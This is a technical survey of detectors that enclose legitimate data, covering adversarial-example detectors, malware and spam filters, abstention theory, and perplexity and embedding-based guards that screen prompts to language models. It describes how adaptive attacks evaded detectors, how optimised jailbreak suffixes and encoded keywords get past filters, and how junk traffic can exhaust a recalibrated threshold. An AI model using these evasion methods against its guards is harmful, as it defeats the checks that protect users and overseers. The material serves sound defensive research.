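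The detector closest to an enclosure used kernel density estimation on the features from the network's last hidden layer. It flagged an image if the image's density among the training images of the predicted class was too low. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it failed even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. The altered photograph had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases, so a threshold would tend to flag the originals first.

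The detector did catch ordinary attacks on handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner therefore gave their attack the additional goal of making the altered digit's density higher than that of half the training images. The density term in the 2013 PDF attack works on the same principle. A threshold strict enough to flag a digit that meets this goal would also reject about half of the legitimate digits. The attack succeeded, but the average distance between original and altered digits rose from 2.05 to 3.81, and people could begin to notice the changes. The attacker didn't need the defender's data, since a separate sample a twentieth the size of the full training set worked equally well.

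Another of the ten detectors relied on directions in which natural digits hardly vary. Altered digits stood out in those directions, but Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the image, where pixels are almost always zero in natural digits and slightly above zero in typical altered ones. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, and photographs have no such border. A tight boundary along a feature the attacker doesn't need to change makes the attack hardly any harder.

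The detector that held up longest measured how much a network's answers varied under random changes to the network. It still caught 60% of the images altered by the first attack designed for it, and a defender who stopped testing there would have reported a partial success. That attack fell short because its objective varied too widely in size, and an attack with a better objective defeated this detector too.

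### Detection at one distance implies classification at half that distance

Researchers turned to detecting altered images partly because it seemed easier than labelling them correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two problems are closely linked.

Tramèr defines robustness for a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. The classifier is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance ε. A classifier that rejects everything is therefore not robust, because it never labels x. From any classifier with a rejection option, one can build a classifier without one that is robust at distance ε/2 on every input where the original is robust at distance ε.

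The new classifier first runs the old system on the altered input x̂. If the system gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input the system accepts, and uses that input's label.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The search must then find an input that the system accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and within that distance the system never accepts a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

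Conversely, a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust to changes of size ε. The detector rejects any input if a change of up to ε/2 would alter the classifier's label. But it also rejects untouched inputs on which the classifier isn't robust. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr cites was robust on about 79% of photographs when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 of 255 steps. The detector built from it would handle changes of up to 8 steps, but it would reject or mislabel about 21% of untouched photographs.

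The proof works only for measures of distance in which a detour through another point is never shorter than the direct path, which excludes the size of a sticker on an image, for example. The proof also ignores how much computation the classifier needs. For a deep network, searching everything within ε/2 is infeasible, so nobody can use the constructed classifier in practice. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the classifier needs no more training data than the original detector, and evidence suggests that data, more than computation, limits robust classifiers. He acknowledges that the question is open.

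The theorem gives a quick check on published detectors, whose error under attack is at most the sum of their false-positive rate, false-negative rate and ordinary labelling error. Tramèr applied this to 14 detectors and found that the results of 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best ones known. One had a false-positive rate of 20%, a false-negative rate of at most 19% and a labelling error of 5% on CIFAR-10, so it should have handled at least 56% of photographs correctly at distances up to 4. By the theorem, that implies a classifier at least 56% accurate at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier managed 10%. The detector's developers also tested it on handwritten digits at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could swap one digit for another.

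The generative classifier of Li and colleagues also failed the check. Its reported results implied 80% accuracy at half the tested distance, where the best classifier reached 44%. Later attacks broke it. Tramèr blames such results mainly on tests that used fixed attacks or weak adaptive ones. A detector that really achieved them would be a breakthrough in classification, and its developers should present it as one.

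Results for systems with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit the theorem well. One certified classifier handled 39% of CIFAR-10 photographs for changes of up to 4 steps, and a certified detector handled 37% for changes of up to 8. The classifier handled 33% for changes of up to 8 steps, and the detector handled 32% for changes of up to 16.

The theorem limits systems that sort inputs into several classes and may also reject them. In a spam filter, by contrast, attackers alter only spam, which the filter should flag anyway, so it can resist large changes by flagging more mail overall. Its resistance is limited by the false-positive rate and by how closely spam's features can match those of legitimate mail.

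### When imitation is expensive

A defence that an informed attacker can beat may still be useful if beating it takes enough effort. Tramèr's result suggests that a rejection option can roughly double the change an attacker has to make to an image, compared with a classifier of the same accuracy that has no such option. The density detector came close on handwritten digits, where the required change rose by 86%.

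On photographs, the gain was too small to matter. The detector that read the network's inner layers raised the average change an attacker had to make on CIFAR-10 by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still couldn't tell the altered photographs from the originals. In the 2023 attacks on confidence-calibrated networks, too, most of the resistance survived on digits but little on photographs.

How much enclosure seems to help also depends on the attack. Biggio and Roli recommend attacks that go as far into the target class as the permitted change allows, instead of stopping just across the boundary. The tests of deep neural rejection used such attacks.

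How hard it is to evade a malware detector depends on what its features record. Lux0R, a PDF detector, uses the functions that a file's embedded script refers to when it runs. When its developers added all such references from several legitimate files to malicious ones, the detector still caught most of the malware. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* recommends these dynamic features because an attacker can change them only by changing what the file does. Where running every file is impractical, it suggests combining several kinds of static feature, so that the attacker has to imitate all of them at once.

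Imitating legitimate data can also cost an attacker money. In 2006 and 2007, spammers put their messages into images to avoid text filters, and researchers responded with classifiers that used visual features to distinguish spam images from photographs and charts. Biggio and colleagues point out in their 2014 chapter that to match those features, spammers would have needed more colours and elements in each image, which would have made the files larger and more expensive to send in bulk. Image spam declined before spammers tried this. It is unclear how much the filters contributed, since even ordinary image spam took more time to make and more bandwidth to send than text.

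## Where does the false-positive cost come from, and can it be lowered?

An enclosing classifier flags some legitimate inputs even when nobody is attacking it. Some of these are rare and fall outside any tight boundary. False positives also arise because the defender has to estimate the boundary from a limited sample, errors add up across features, and legitimate use changes after training. These causes need different remedies, and some false positives remain whatever the defender does.

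### Rare but legitimate inputs

A density level set is already the smallest region for its false-positive rate, so lowering that rate requires a larger region. How much larger depends on the tails of the data.

For a normally distributed feature, the interval that flags 1% of legitimate inputs extends 2.58 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The interval that flags 0.01% extends 3.89, so cutting false positives a hundredfold widens the interval by only about half. File sizes and word counts often have heavier tails. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for such data, the same cut makes the interval nearly five times as wide. Transforming the feature sometimes helps, for example by taking the logarithm of a file's size.

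The rare inputs often come from the same people. Someone who writes in an uncommon language or uses unusual software lands outside the boundary repeatedly. A false-positive rate of 1% can therefore mean that a filter blocks a few users most of the time and everyone else rarely.

### Many features and a limited sample

A simple way to enclose the data is to set a lower and an upper bound on every feature and flag any input that falls outside any of them. Suppose each pair of bounds contains 99.9% of legitimate values. With 500 independent features, a legitimate input stays within all the bounds with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the classifier flags about 39% of legitimate inputs.

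To hold the total false-positive rate to 1%, each pair of bounds can exclude only about 0.002% of legitimate values. If the features are normally distributed, this moves each bound from about 3.3 to about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean. An attacker who changes one feature gains about 30% more room, but the volume of the accepted region grows by a factor of about 10⁵⁶.

Real features usually overlap in what they measure, which changes the total false-positive rate. If all 500 always fell outside their bounds on the same inputs, the original bounds would reject only 0.1% of legitimate inputs. However the features depend on each other, the bounds can't reject more than 500 × 0.1%, or 50%.

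A rule that limits an input's total distance from the centre doesn't add up errors in this way, but it can miss a large change to one feature. With 10 independent normal features and a false-positive rate of 1%, one feature can be 3.8 standard deviations from its average before the rule flags an otherwise typical input. With 500 features, it can be 8.8 standard deviations from its average, because the limit has to allow for ordinary variation in the other 499.

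Estimating the bounds from data makes the problem worse. Suppose the defender sets each feature's bounds at the lowest and highest values among n legitimate examples. For any continuous feature, a new legitimate value falls outside those bounds with probability 2/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. With 10,000 examples, that probability is 0.02% per feature. With 500 independent features, the filter rejects 9.5% of new legitimate inputs, although it rejects none of its training examples. Lowering that rate to 1% would take about 100,000 examples.

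### Drift in legitimate use

A boundary that fits perfectly at training gets worse as legitimate inputs change. Suppose an interval centered on the mean of one normally distributed feature flags 1% of legitimate inputs. If that mean later moves by one standard deviation, the false-positive rate rises to 5.8%.

When a filter uses many features, small shifts in the legitimate data can greatly increase false positives. In the 500-feature filter with bounds at 4.3 standard deviations, a shift of half a standard deviation in every feature raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 4%, and a shift of a full standard deviation raises it to 24%.

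When legitimate use changes, more training data from before the change doesn't help, and the classifier can't tell from one input whether that input is a new kind of legitimate use or a new kind of attack.

### Why 1% is often too many

Suppose a filter receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are malicious. It detects 95% of the malicious inputs and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

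In general, if π is the share of inputs that are malicious, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are genuine = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Raising the detection rate D from 95% to 100% adds only five true alarms a day. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate F would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one legitimate input in 10,500.

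*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. Axelsson concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits the performance of such a system, contrary to what people had thought.

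A decade later, Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed in *Outside the Closed World* that researchers had studied machine learning for intrusion detection extensively, but that operators rarely used it on real networks. They argued that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks where machine learning succeeds. The difficulties they discuss include the serious consequences of errors and the great diversity of normal traffic. They also note that an alarm shows only that something is unusual, while an operator needs to know whether it is harmful, a weakness that enclosure shares.

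Measuring false-positive rates near 0.01% also takes far larger test sets than the 500 files of the 2013 PDF study. If a filter flags none of 4,459 legitimate test files, the operator can be 95% sure only that the true rate is below about 0.07%. At a million inputs a day, that could still mean almost 700 false alarms. Confirming a rate below 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 legitimate test files with no false positives.

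### A guarantee for classifiers that may abstain

There are some theoretical guarantees about how many legitimate inputs a classifier must reject to withstand arbitrary attacks. They apply to classifiers that are allowed to abstain, and a filter that abstains usually blocks the input.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first such guarantee that doesn't limit how the attacker changes the inputs. The learner receives n labelled examples from a training distribution P and trains a classifier h. It then receives n unlabelled inputs, also drawn from P, but an attacker who knows h and the learning algorithm may have replaced any number of them with anything. The learner decides which inputs to reject only after seeing this batch.

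Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h so that it labels every training example correctly.
2. Look for another classifier of the same family that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as much of the new batch as possible.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch.

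The method assumes the family contains the true labelling rule. That rule agrees with h on the training examples, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When the search stops, h therefore disagrees with the true rule on at most a fraction ε of the batch. Each round removes more than ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the rejected region has a fairly simple shape. Since that region contains none of the n training examples, it is unlikely to contain many other inputs from P.

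The bound depends on the VC dimension d of the family, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, d is the number of features plus one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of inputs from P that the algorithm rejects is at most

(1/n) × [(2d/ε) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)]

The table applies this formula to linear classifiers with a million training examples, a million new inputs and δ = 5%.

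| Number of features | Rejections if errors are at most 10% | Rejections if errors are at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | at most 0.5% | at most 4.6% |
| 500 | at most 21% | no guarantee |

The formula requires about 5 million examples with 10 features, and about 290 million with 500, to guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below 1%. These are worst-case figures, and a real filter may need far fewer. But the rate can't be improved in general, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families every learner's expected sum of errors and rejections is at least a constant times √(d/n). Without an attacker, the error falls roughly as d/n, so halving the guaranteed error takes about twice as much data, compared with four times as much here.

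The bound covers all inputs drawn from P, which normally include malicious ones. If only half of P is legitimate, the false-positive rate could be twice the figure in the table.

### What the guarantee assumes

The unlabelled batch is essential because an attacker can send thousands of near copies of one input that h gets wrong, and only the batch shows that they are crowded together. Unlabelled traffic exposed the spammer who copied a common message in the same way.

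Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each image, slightly changing one pixel in each copy. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain when its confidence is low, rejected 21% of ordinary letters but still misclassified every copy. A much simpler method trained a second classifier to distinguish the training letters from the new batch and rejected any image that clearly belonged to the new batch. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters.

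By the same logic, the algorithm will reject a harmless crowd of messages, such as those a company sends when it first makes an announcement to all its customers. The guarantee covers only inputs from P, not new kinds of legitimate use. If replacing a share D of the inputs from P would turn them into the new traffic, the share rejected can rise by up to D. For example, if 5% of legitimate inputs are of a new kind, the algorithm may reject all of them in addition to its usual share.

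Imperfect labels also limit what a learner can guarantee. Suppose the best classifier in the family mislabels 0.1% of inputs both before and during the attack. By a lower bound in the same paper, no learner can then guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below √(0.001/8), or about 1.1%. For half of its alarms to be genuine, the filter with a million inputs a day would need a false-positive rate less than a hundredth of that.

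### Faster algorithms and their conditions

Rejectron also depends on a procedure that finds the best-fitting classifier in a family, and for many simple families no fast procedure exists. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether another algorithm could avoid this problem. It proves that the task gets no easier if the learner may reject the whole new batch as soon as it detects a change, instead of rejecting inputs one by one. If the training data can have any distribution, no fast algorithm can do either task even for linear classifiers, unless a long-standing problem that most researchers believe is intractable turns out to be easy.

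They also found a fast algorithm that avoids this obstacle for linear classifiers and any training distribution if, before the new batch arrives, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses. A malware laboratory could do something similar by building test files and running them.

Another approach is to assume that the training data has a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution or independent yes-or-no features that are equally likely to be yes or no. Under such assumptions, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives much faster algorithms for several families of classifiers. One family consists of rules that flag an input if it contains any of s combinations of features, which is similar to how many malware signatures work. For this family, the running time grows exponentially with the square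 of log s, whereas the earlier method's grew exponentially with roughly √s. The algorithm repeatedly looks for regions where new inputs are far more common than the training data would suggest, and rejects the inputs in those regions.

Their guarantee weakens as the permitted rejection rate falls. The operator sets a limit η on the share of training-like inputs that the classifier may reject, and part of the error bound is proportional to 1/η. If the best classifier mislabels 0.1% of the training data and none of the new inputs, the bound on errors among the new inputs is about 2% when η is 10% and about 20% when η is 1%. Real emails and PDF files don't follow such tidy distributions, so these results don't yet give an operator a usable guarantee.

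### Deciding one input at a time

Most filters have to judge each input as it arrives and can't wait for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model in which inputs arrive one by one. At each step, an attacker either inserts an input of its choice or lets an ordinary one through. The learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Every wrong label counts as an error, and so does abstaining on an ordinary input, but abstaining on an inserted input does not.

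The results depend heavily on whether the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. If it does, the method of Goel and colleagues keeps the total cost over T inputs to the order of d² log T, however many inputs the attacker inserts. In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this to at most

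d × log(1 + β) / log(4/3) mistakes and, on average, at most 2T/β abstentions on ordinary inputs

where the operator chooses β. For linear classifiers with 10 features and a million inputs, setting β to a million allows at most 528 mistakes and an average of no more than two false abstentions.

The learner keeps every classifier that agrees with the labels seen so far. For each new input, it splits these classifiers into those that label the input malicious and those that label it legitimate. If both groups are still large by a measure based on the known distribution, it abstains. Otherwise it uses the larger group's label. If that label is wrong, the learner discards the larger group and the measure shrinks by a constant factor, so the learner can't make many mistakes.

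The false-positive cost is far higher if the learner doesn't know the distribution. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every family with a finite VC dimension, keeping both kinds of error to roughly T^(3/4). Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues then reached the best rates possible in general, on the order of T^α mistakes and d × T^(1−α) false abstentions, where the operator chooses α between 0 and 1. For the same million inputs, ignoring constant factors, α = 1/2 gives about 1,000 mistakes and 11,000 false abstentions, while α = 2/3 gives about 10,000 mistakes and 1,100 false abstentions.

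These rates apply to an attacker who fixes the inserted inputs in advance. The paper has a similar result for linear classifiers when the attacker reacts to the filter, but with an extra term proportional to p⁵ log⁵ T, where p is the number of features. With 10 features and a million inputs, that term far exceeds the number of inputs, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. All of these results assume that the true labelling rule belongs to the family.

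### Abstaining when features can move a long way

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who exploits the large feature shifts that tiny image changes can cause, as in the robot tests. This attacker can move the features any distance, but only in randomly chosen directions. A classifier that can't abstain must label every point in the feature space, including points far from all the data. At least one class therefore gets no more than half of that distant region, and an attack on an input from that class succeeds in nearly half of the directions.

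The defence gives an input the label of the nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and abstains otherwise. Having many features helps, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is very unlikely to pass close to any particular example of another class. The defence also deletes training examples that lie within a distance σ of an example from another class.

The test of this defence used CIFAR-10 photographs and 512 features that a network had learned from labelled images. An ordinary linear classifier on those features mislabelled 5.6% of untouched photographs and every attacked one. With τ = 2 and σ slightly smaller than τ, the defence abstained on 0.1% of untouched photographs and mislabelled 22% of attacked ones. Raising σ to equal τ reduced errors on attacked photographs to 4.8% and raised abstentions on untouched ones to 3.3%. With both parameters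 at 3, errors fell to 2.8% and abstentions rose to 10.6%.

Real attackers choose their direction, and one who imitates legitimate inputs moves directly toward them, so the result supports using abstention against blind spots but not against mimicry. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that, for a two-class problem, robustness and ordinary performance conflict whichever abstention region is chosen.

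### Training on attacks instead

Retraining on realistic attacks can produce fewer false positives than enclosing the legitimate data, because it moves the boundary only where those attacks occur. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested retraining on PDF malware detectors with EvadeML, the 2016 attack from the previous section that edits real PDF files. They ran EvadeML on 40 malicious files, added the versions that evaded the detector to the training data, retrained, and repeated this for about ten rounds.

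The table gives, for each of two detectors, the share of 100 other malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past it. Both detectors are SVMs with an RBF kernel, and their features record which paths occur in a PDF's tree of objects. SL2013 is the predecessor of Hidost, a detector from the previous section.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained on working attack files | 96% | 98% |
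| Retrained on simulated changes to the features | 62% | 70% |
| The same simulation, with conserved features held fixed | 87% | 100% |

Retraining on working attack files did almost no harm to performance on ordinary data. Like the original, the retrained Hidost ranked a random malicious file above a random legitimate one more than 99.9% of the time, and it caught more malware than the original when the false-positive rate was close to zero. Retraining on simulated changes did more harm. The classifier still ranked the malicious file higher more than 99% of the time, but its detection rate fell considerably at false-positive rates below 1%, the range an operator needs when attacks are rare.

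Retraining proved weaker when the researchers tried other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose harmless features to add, got every malicious file past most of the detectors that had resisted EvadeML. The detectors retrained on simulated changes with conserved features held fixed stopped all of MalGAN's files. Retraining on one kind of attack works well and causes few false positives, but the defender has to know the attack. Enclosure causes more false positives but covers attacks that nobody has foreseen. A defender can combine them by retraining against known attacks and enclosing the legitimate data only as tightly as the limit on false positives still allows.

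### Better features

Conserved features are ones that an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware, such as the path in a PDF that leads to an embedded script. Tong and colleagues found 8 among SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 among Hidost's 961.

Conserved features are hard to evade but don't always separate the classes well, since legitimate PDFs contain scripts too. A version of SL2013 with only the 8 conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but at a false-positive rate of 4% it missed 11% of ordinary malware. Conserved features can also be evaded. On PDFRate, a detector that counts keywords, the researchers wrote the relevant keywords in a numeric code that PDF readers decode but the feature extractor didn't. This got every file past a classifier that used only conserved features. A classifier that used all the features, retrained on simulated attacks that left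 the conserved ones unchanged, still caught 98%.

Features that are hard to change leave less room for mimicry, so the defender can use a looser boundary around everything else. With a smaller set of features, fewer errors accumulate and the same guarantee requires far less data. Removing features at random would not limit mimicry in this way, because the remaining ones might be easy to imitate.

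### More data, recalibration and drift

More legitimate data reduces the error in estimating the boundary. The gap between known and unknown distributions in the one-by-one results shows how much this error can matter. But more of the same data doesn't remove the distribution's tails or prepare the filter for new kinds of legitimate use.

The quickest remedy for drift is to recalibrate, which means resetting the threshold on recent legitimate inputs. This restores the intended false-positive rate but can weaken the filter, so it is a stopgap until the defender can retrain. In the one-feature example, the legitimate average moved by one standard deviation. If the defender widens the old interval around its old centre until it again flags 1% of legitimate inputs, it becomes 29% wider. Refitting the interval around the new average restores the 1% rate without widening it.

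Both methods need recent inputs that are known to be legitimate. If an operator instead resets the threshold every day to flag the 1% of all traffic with the highest scores, an attacker can send obvious junk that makes up 1% of the traffic. The junk uses up the whole allowance, and the filter accepts everything else, including the real attacks.

### A second check instead of a block

A false positive does less harm if the filter sends the input to another check instead of blocking it. In the example with a million inputs a day, suppose a second classifier with the same error rates checks every flagged input. If its errors are independent of the first one's, about 100 false alarms and 90 true ones remain, so almost half of the remaining alarms are genuine.

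This calculation assumes that the two checks raise false alarms independently, which is its weak point. Two classifiers that both flag unfamiliar inputs will tend to flag the same rare but legitimate ones. If the second check also flags 30% of the first one's false alarms, about 3,000 remain. A better second check uses different evidence, for example by running the file or asking the sender to confirm. Each added check also lowers the detection rate, because an attacker has to pass only one of them.

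Human reviewers can supply such evidence, but the base rate limits how much they can do. At two minutes per alarm, 10,000 alarms a day would occupy about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Since more than 99% of the alarms would be false, reviewers might also stop looking closely.

Lecture slides from Stanford that draw on Sommer and Paxson's paper suggest reducing the load with measures such as narrowing the detector's task, processing alerts before people see them, and giving analysts information that speeds up inspection. They also recommend computing features over suitable intervals. If the million inputs come from 10,000 accounts, a system that makes one decision per account per day, with the same 1% false-positive rate, raises about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. However, it may act only after some of the malicious inputs have got through.

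Waiting can also provide evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, under which a firm waits for some time before responding to a signal.

### Randomised thresholds

Random flagging raised the detection rate in El-Yaniv and Nisenson's game, and it can also reduce false positives. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio analysed this as a game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. The attacker is rewarded for every attack, even a detected one, but is penalised if detected. The defender wants to reduce the attacker's net gain but is also penalised for false alarms.

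They proved that the defender should choose at random among a few simple rules, each flagging every input whose reward to an attacker exceeds some threshold. The attacker's best response is to copy the distribution of legitimate behaviour, but only among the behaviours that give the highest reward.

Suppose that 90% of legitimate accounts on a messaging service send 10 messages a day and the other 10% send 100. A spammer gains 1 unit per message and loses 180 if the service detects the account. If a fixed rule flags every heavy sender, the false-positive rate is 10%, and the spammer does best by sending 10 messages, for a gain of 10. If the service instead flags each heavy sender with a probability of 50%, sending 100 messages gains the spammer 100 − 0.5 × 180 = 10 on average. The spammer does no better than before, and the false-positive rate falls to 5%.

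This works only if the attacker loses something lasting when caught. If a new account costs almost nothing, so that the loss is 45 instead of 180, heavy sending yields 55 even when the service catches every heavy sender, and the service can't make it unprofitable at any false-positive rate. Randomising can also treat two users who behave identically differently, which is easier to justify for an extra check than for a block.

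## How well does the idea work for screening prompts to language models?

Companies that run language models often put a filter in front of them, called a guard or guardrail, which scores each prompt and blocks those that look harmful. The legitimate class here is every acceptable prompt, and the malicious class includes both jailbreaks and plainly worded harmful requests. Refusing a harmless request is a false positive, which researchers call over-refusal.

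Enclosing legitimate prompts is harder than enclosing legitimate PDF files. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that people don't check prompts before the model reads them, so an attacker can write anything up to the model's length limit. The model must still understand the request, but a request can be clear without looking unusual. Legitimate prompts also vary more than office email, since people ask about any subject in any language and paste in code or half-finished notes. Estimating density is easier for prompts, though, because a language model is already a density estimate for text. It gives a probability for each next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole prompt.

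### Perplexity filters

Each extra token lowers the probability of a prompt, so filters use an average per token, called perplexity. For a prompt of t tokens,

perplexity(x) = exp[−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. The filter is therefore a low-density rule adjusted for prompt length.

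These filters appeared in 2023 in response to one kind of jailbreak, in which an optimiser searches for a suffix of about 20 tokens that makes the model answer a harmful request. The suffixes are mostly gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts this way and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small early language model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. All scored above 200, except some that still contained the string of exclamation marks the optimiser started from.

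Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful instructions. The filter caught every prompt with an optimised suffix on four of five models and missed 1% on the fifth. But with this threshold, the filter necessarily accepts every AdvBench request without a suffix.

Because perplexity is an average, a long fluent prompt can hide a short strange passage. For example, 180 tokens with a perplexity of 10 followed by 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000 have an overall perplexity of only 20. The researchers therefore also tried a windowed filter, which checks each stretch of 10 tokens separately. An attacker who knows about these filters can search for suffixes that read more naturally, although this weakened the attack in the researchers' tests.

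On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. Depending on the model that computed the probabilities, the rates ranged from 2.7% to 11.1% for whole prompts and from 2.5% to 16.2% for windows. Jain and colleagues call such rates untenable and suggest sending flagged prompts to another check. Because of the threshold they chose, every instruction the whole-prompt filter flagged was less probable per token than any harmful request in AdvBench.

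Among about 175,000 harmless prompts, Alon and Kamfonas found that the high scores came mostly from single words and short phrases, especially those with non-English text, mathematics, code, misspellings or odd symbols. Some scored ten times higher than the attacks. Short prompts tend to score high because one rare token can dominate the average. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.0002 have a perplexity of 100, but the same rare token among 19 others with a probability of 0.1 each gives a perplexity of about 14. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a similar warning about code, web addresses and mathematics, and adds that one threshold may not suit all topics.

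Length helps separate the two groups, because an attack consists of a full request plus a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier built from decision trees on perplexity and length together, using examples of both attacks and ordinary prompts. It caught 355 of the 359 optimised attacks in the test set, but missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, whose perplexity was similar to ordinary text.

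Perplexity filters catch few of the later attacks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guards that also tested 13 configurations, used the same kind of threshold but took it from a different list of harmful requests. The filter had the lowest false-positive rate of the 13 on harmless prompts that sound toxic. It stopped 38% of the prompts with optimised suffixes and none from eight other kinds of jailbreak. Part of the difference from the 2023 results may come from the threshold, because the request with the highest perplexity on the list determines it.

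### Enclosing safe prompts by meaning

T3, the method in *Trust The Typical*, compares prompts by meaning instead of fluency. It works as follows:

1. Three encoders, which are networks that turn text into a list of numbers, place each prompt at a point in a space where prompts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest safe neighbour. It records whether the new prompt lies inside any of these balls (precision) and how many of them contain it (density).
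3. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test. It records what share of the safe prompts lie inside (recall) and whether any do (coverage).
4. This gives 12 numbers per prompt. T3 fits either a mixture of normal distributions or a one-class SVM to the 12 numbers of safe prompts, and flags any prompt whose numbers are unusual.

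The last step resembles the 2015 combiner, which also enclosed the legitimate data in a small space of scores. T3 checks whether these numbers are typical of safe prompts, rather than whether the prompt has a high probability, so it avoids the likelihood paradox. For the main tests, the researchers fitted T3 on 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. They also report that 500 to 1,000 safe prompts were enough for fairly good detection on most test sets.

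### What the scores measure

The paper's FPR@95 scores appear to give the share of harmful prompts missed when the filter accepts 95% of safe ones, a convention from out-of-distribution research. The paper defines FPR@95 the opposite way, as the share of safe prompts flagged, but its numbers don't fit that definition. In one test with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, T3 scored 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. The other scores that can be checked follow the same pattern.

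On this reading, the false-positive rate is 5% throughout, which is high for a service where nearly all prompts are harmless. The table gives the percentage of harmful inputs missed at that rate. Its last column shows the best result from any filter trained on labelled harmful examples.

| Harmful test set | T3, mixture | T3, one-class SVM | Best trained filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 51.7 (Perspective API) |
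| Davidson (offensive tweets) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 10.7 (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (news comments) | 20.8 | 17.2 | 14.1 (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 15.8 | 17.3 | 66.5 (PolyGuard) |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 53.6 | 45.4 | 66.9 (Llama Guard 3) |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 67.0 | 58.5 | 36.0 (Llama Guard 3) |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 59.0 | 68.0 | 78.0 (PolyGuard) |
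| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 78.5 | 87.6 | 72.7 (PolyGuard) |
| OR-Bench (toxic prompts) | 22.2 | 25.2 | 14.8 (Llama Guard 3) |

T3 did very well on offensive tweets but much worse on requests phrased as instructions. Leaving out OR-Bench, it missed between 45% and 88% on four of the five sets of such requests. The best trained filter beat T3 on four of the nine sets. On the Davidson set, the paper's headline comparison is with DuoGuard, which missed 62%, but the Perspective API missed only 10.7%.

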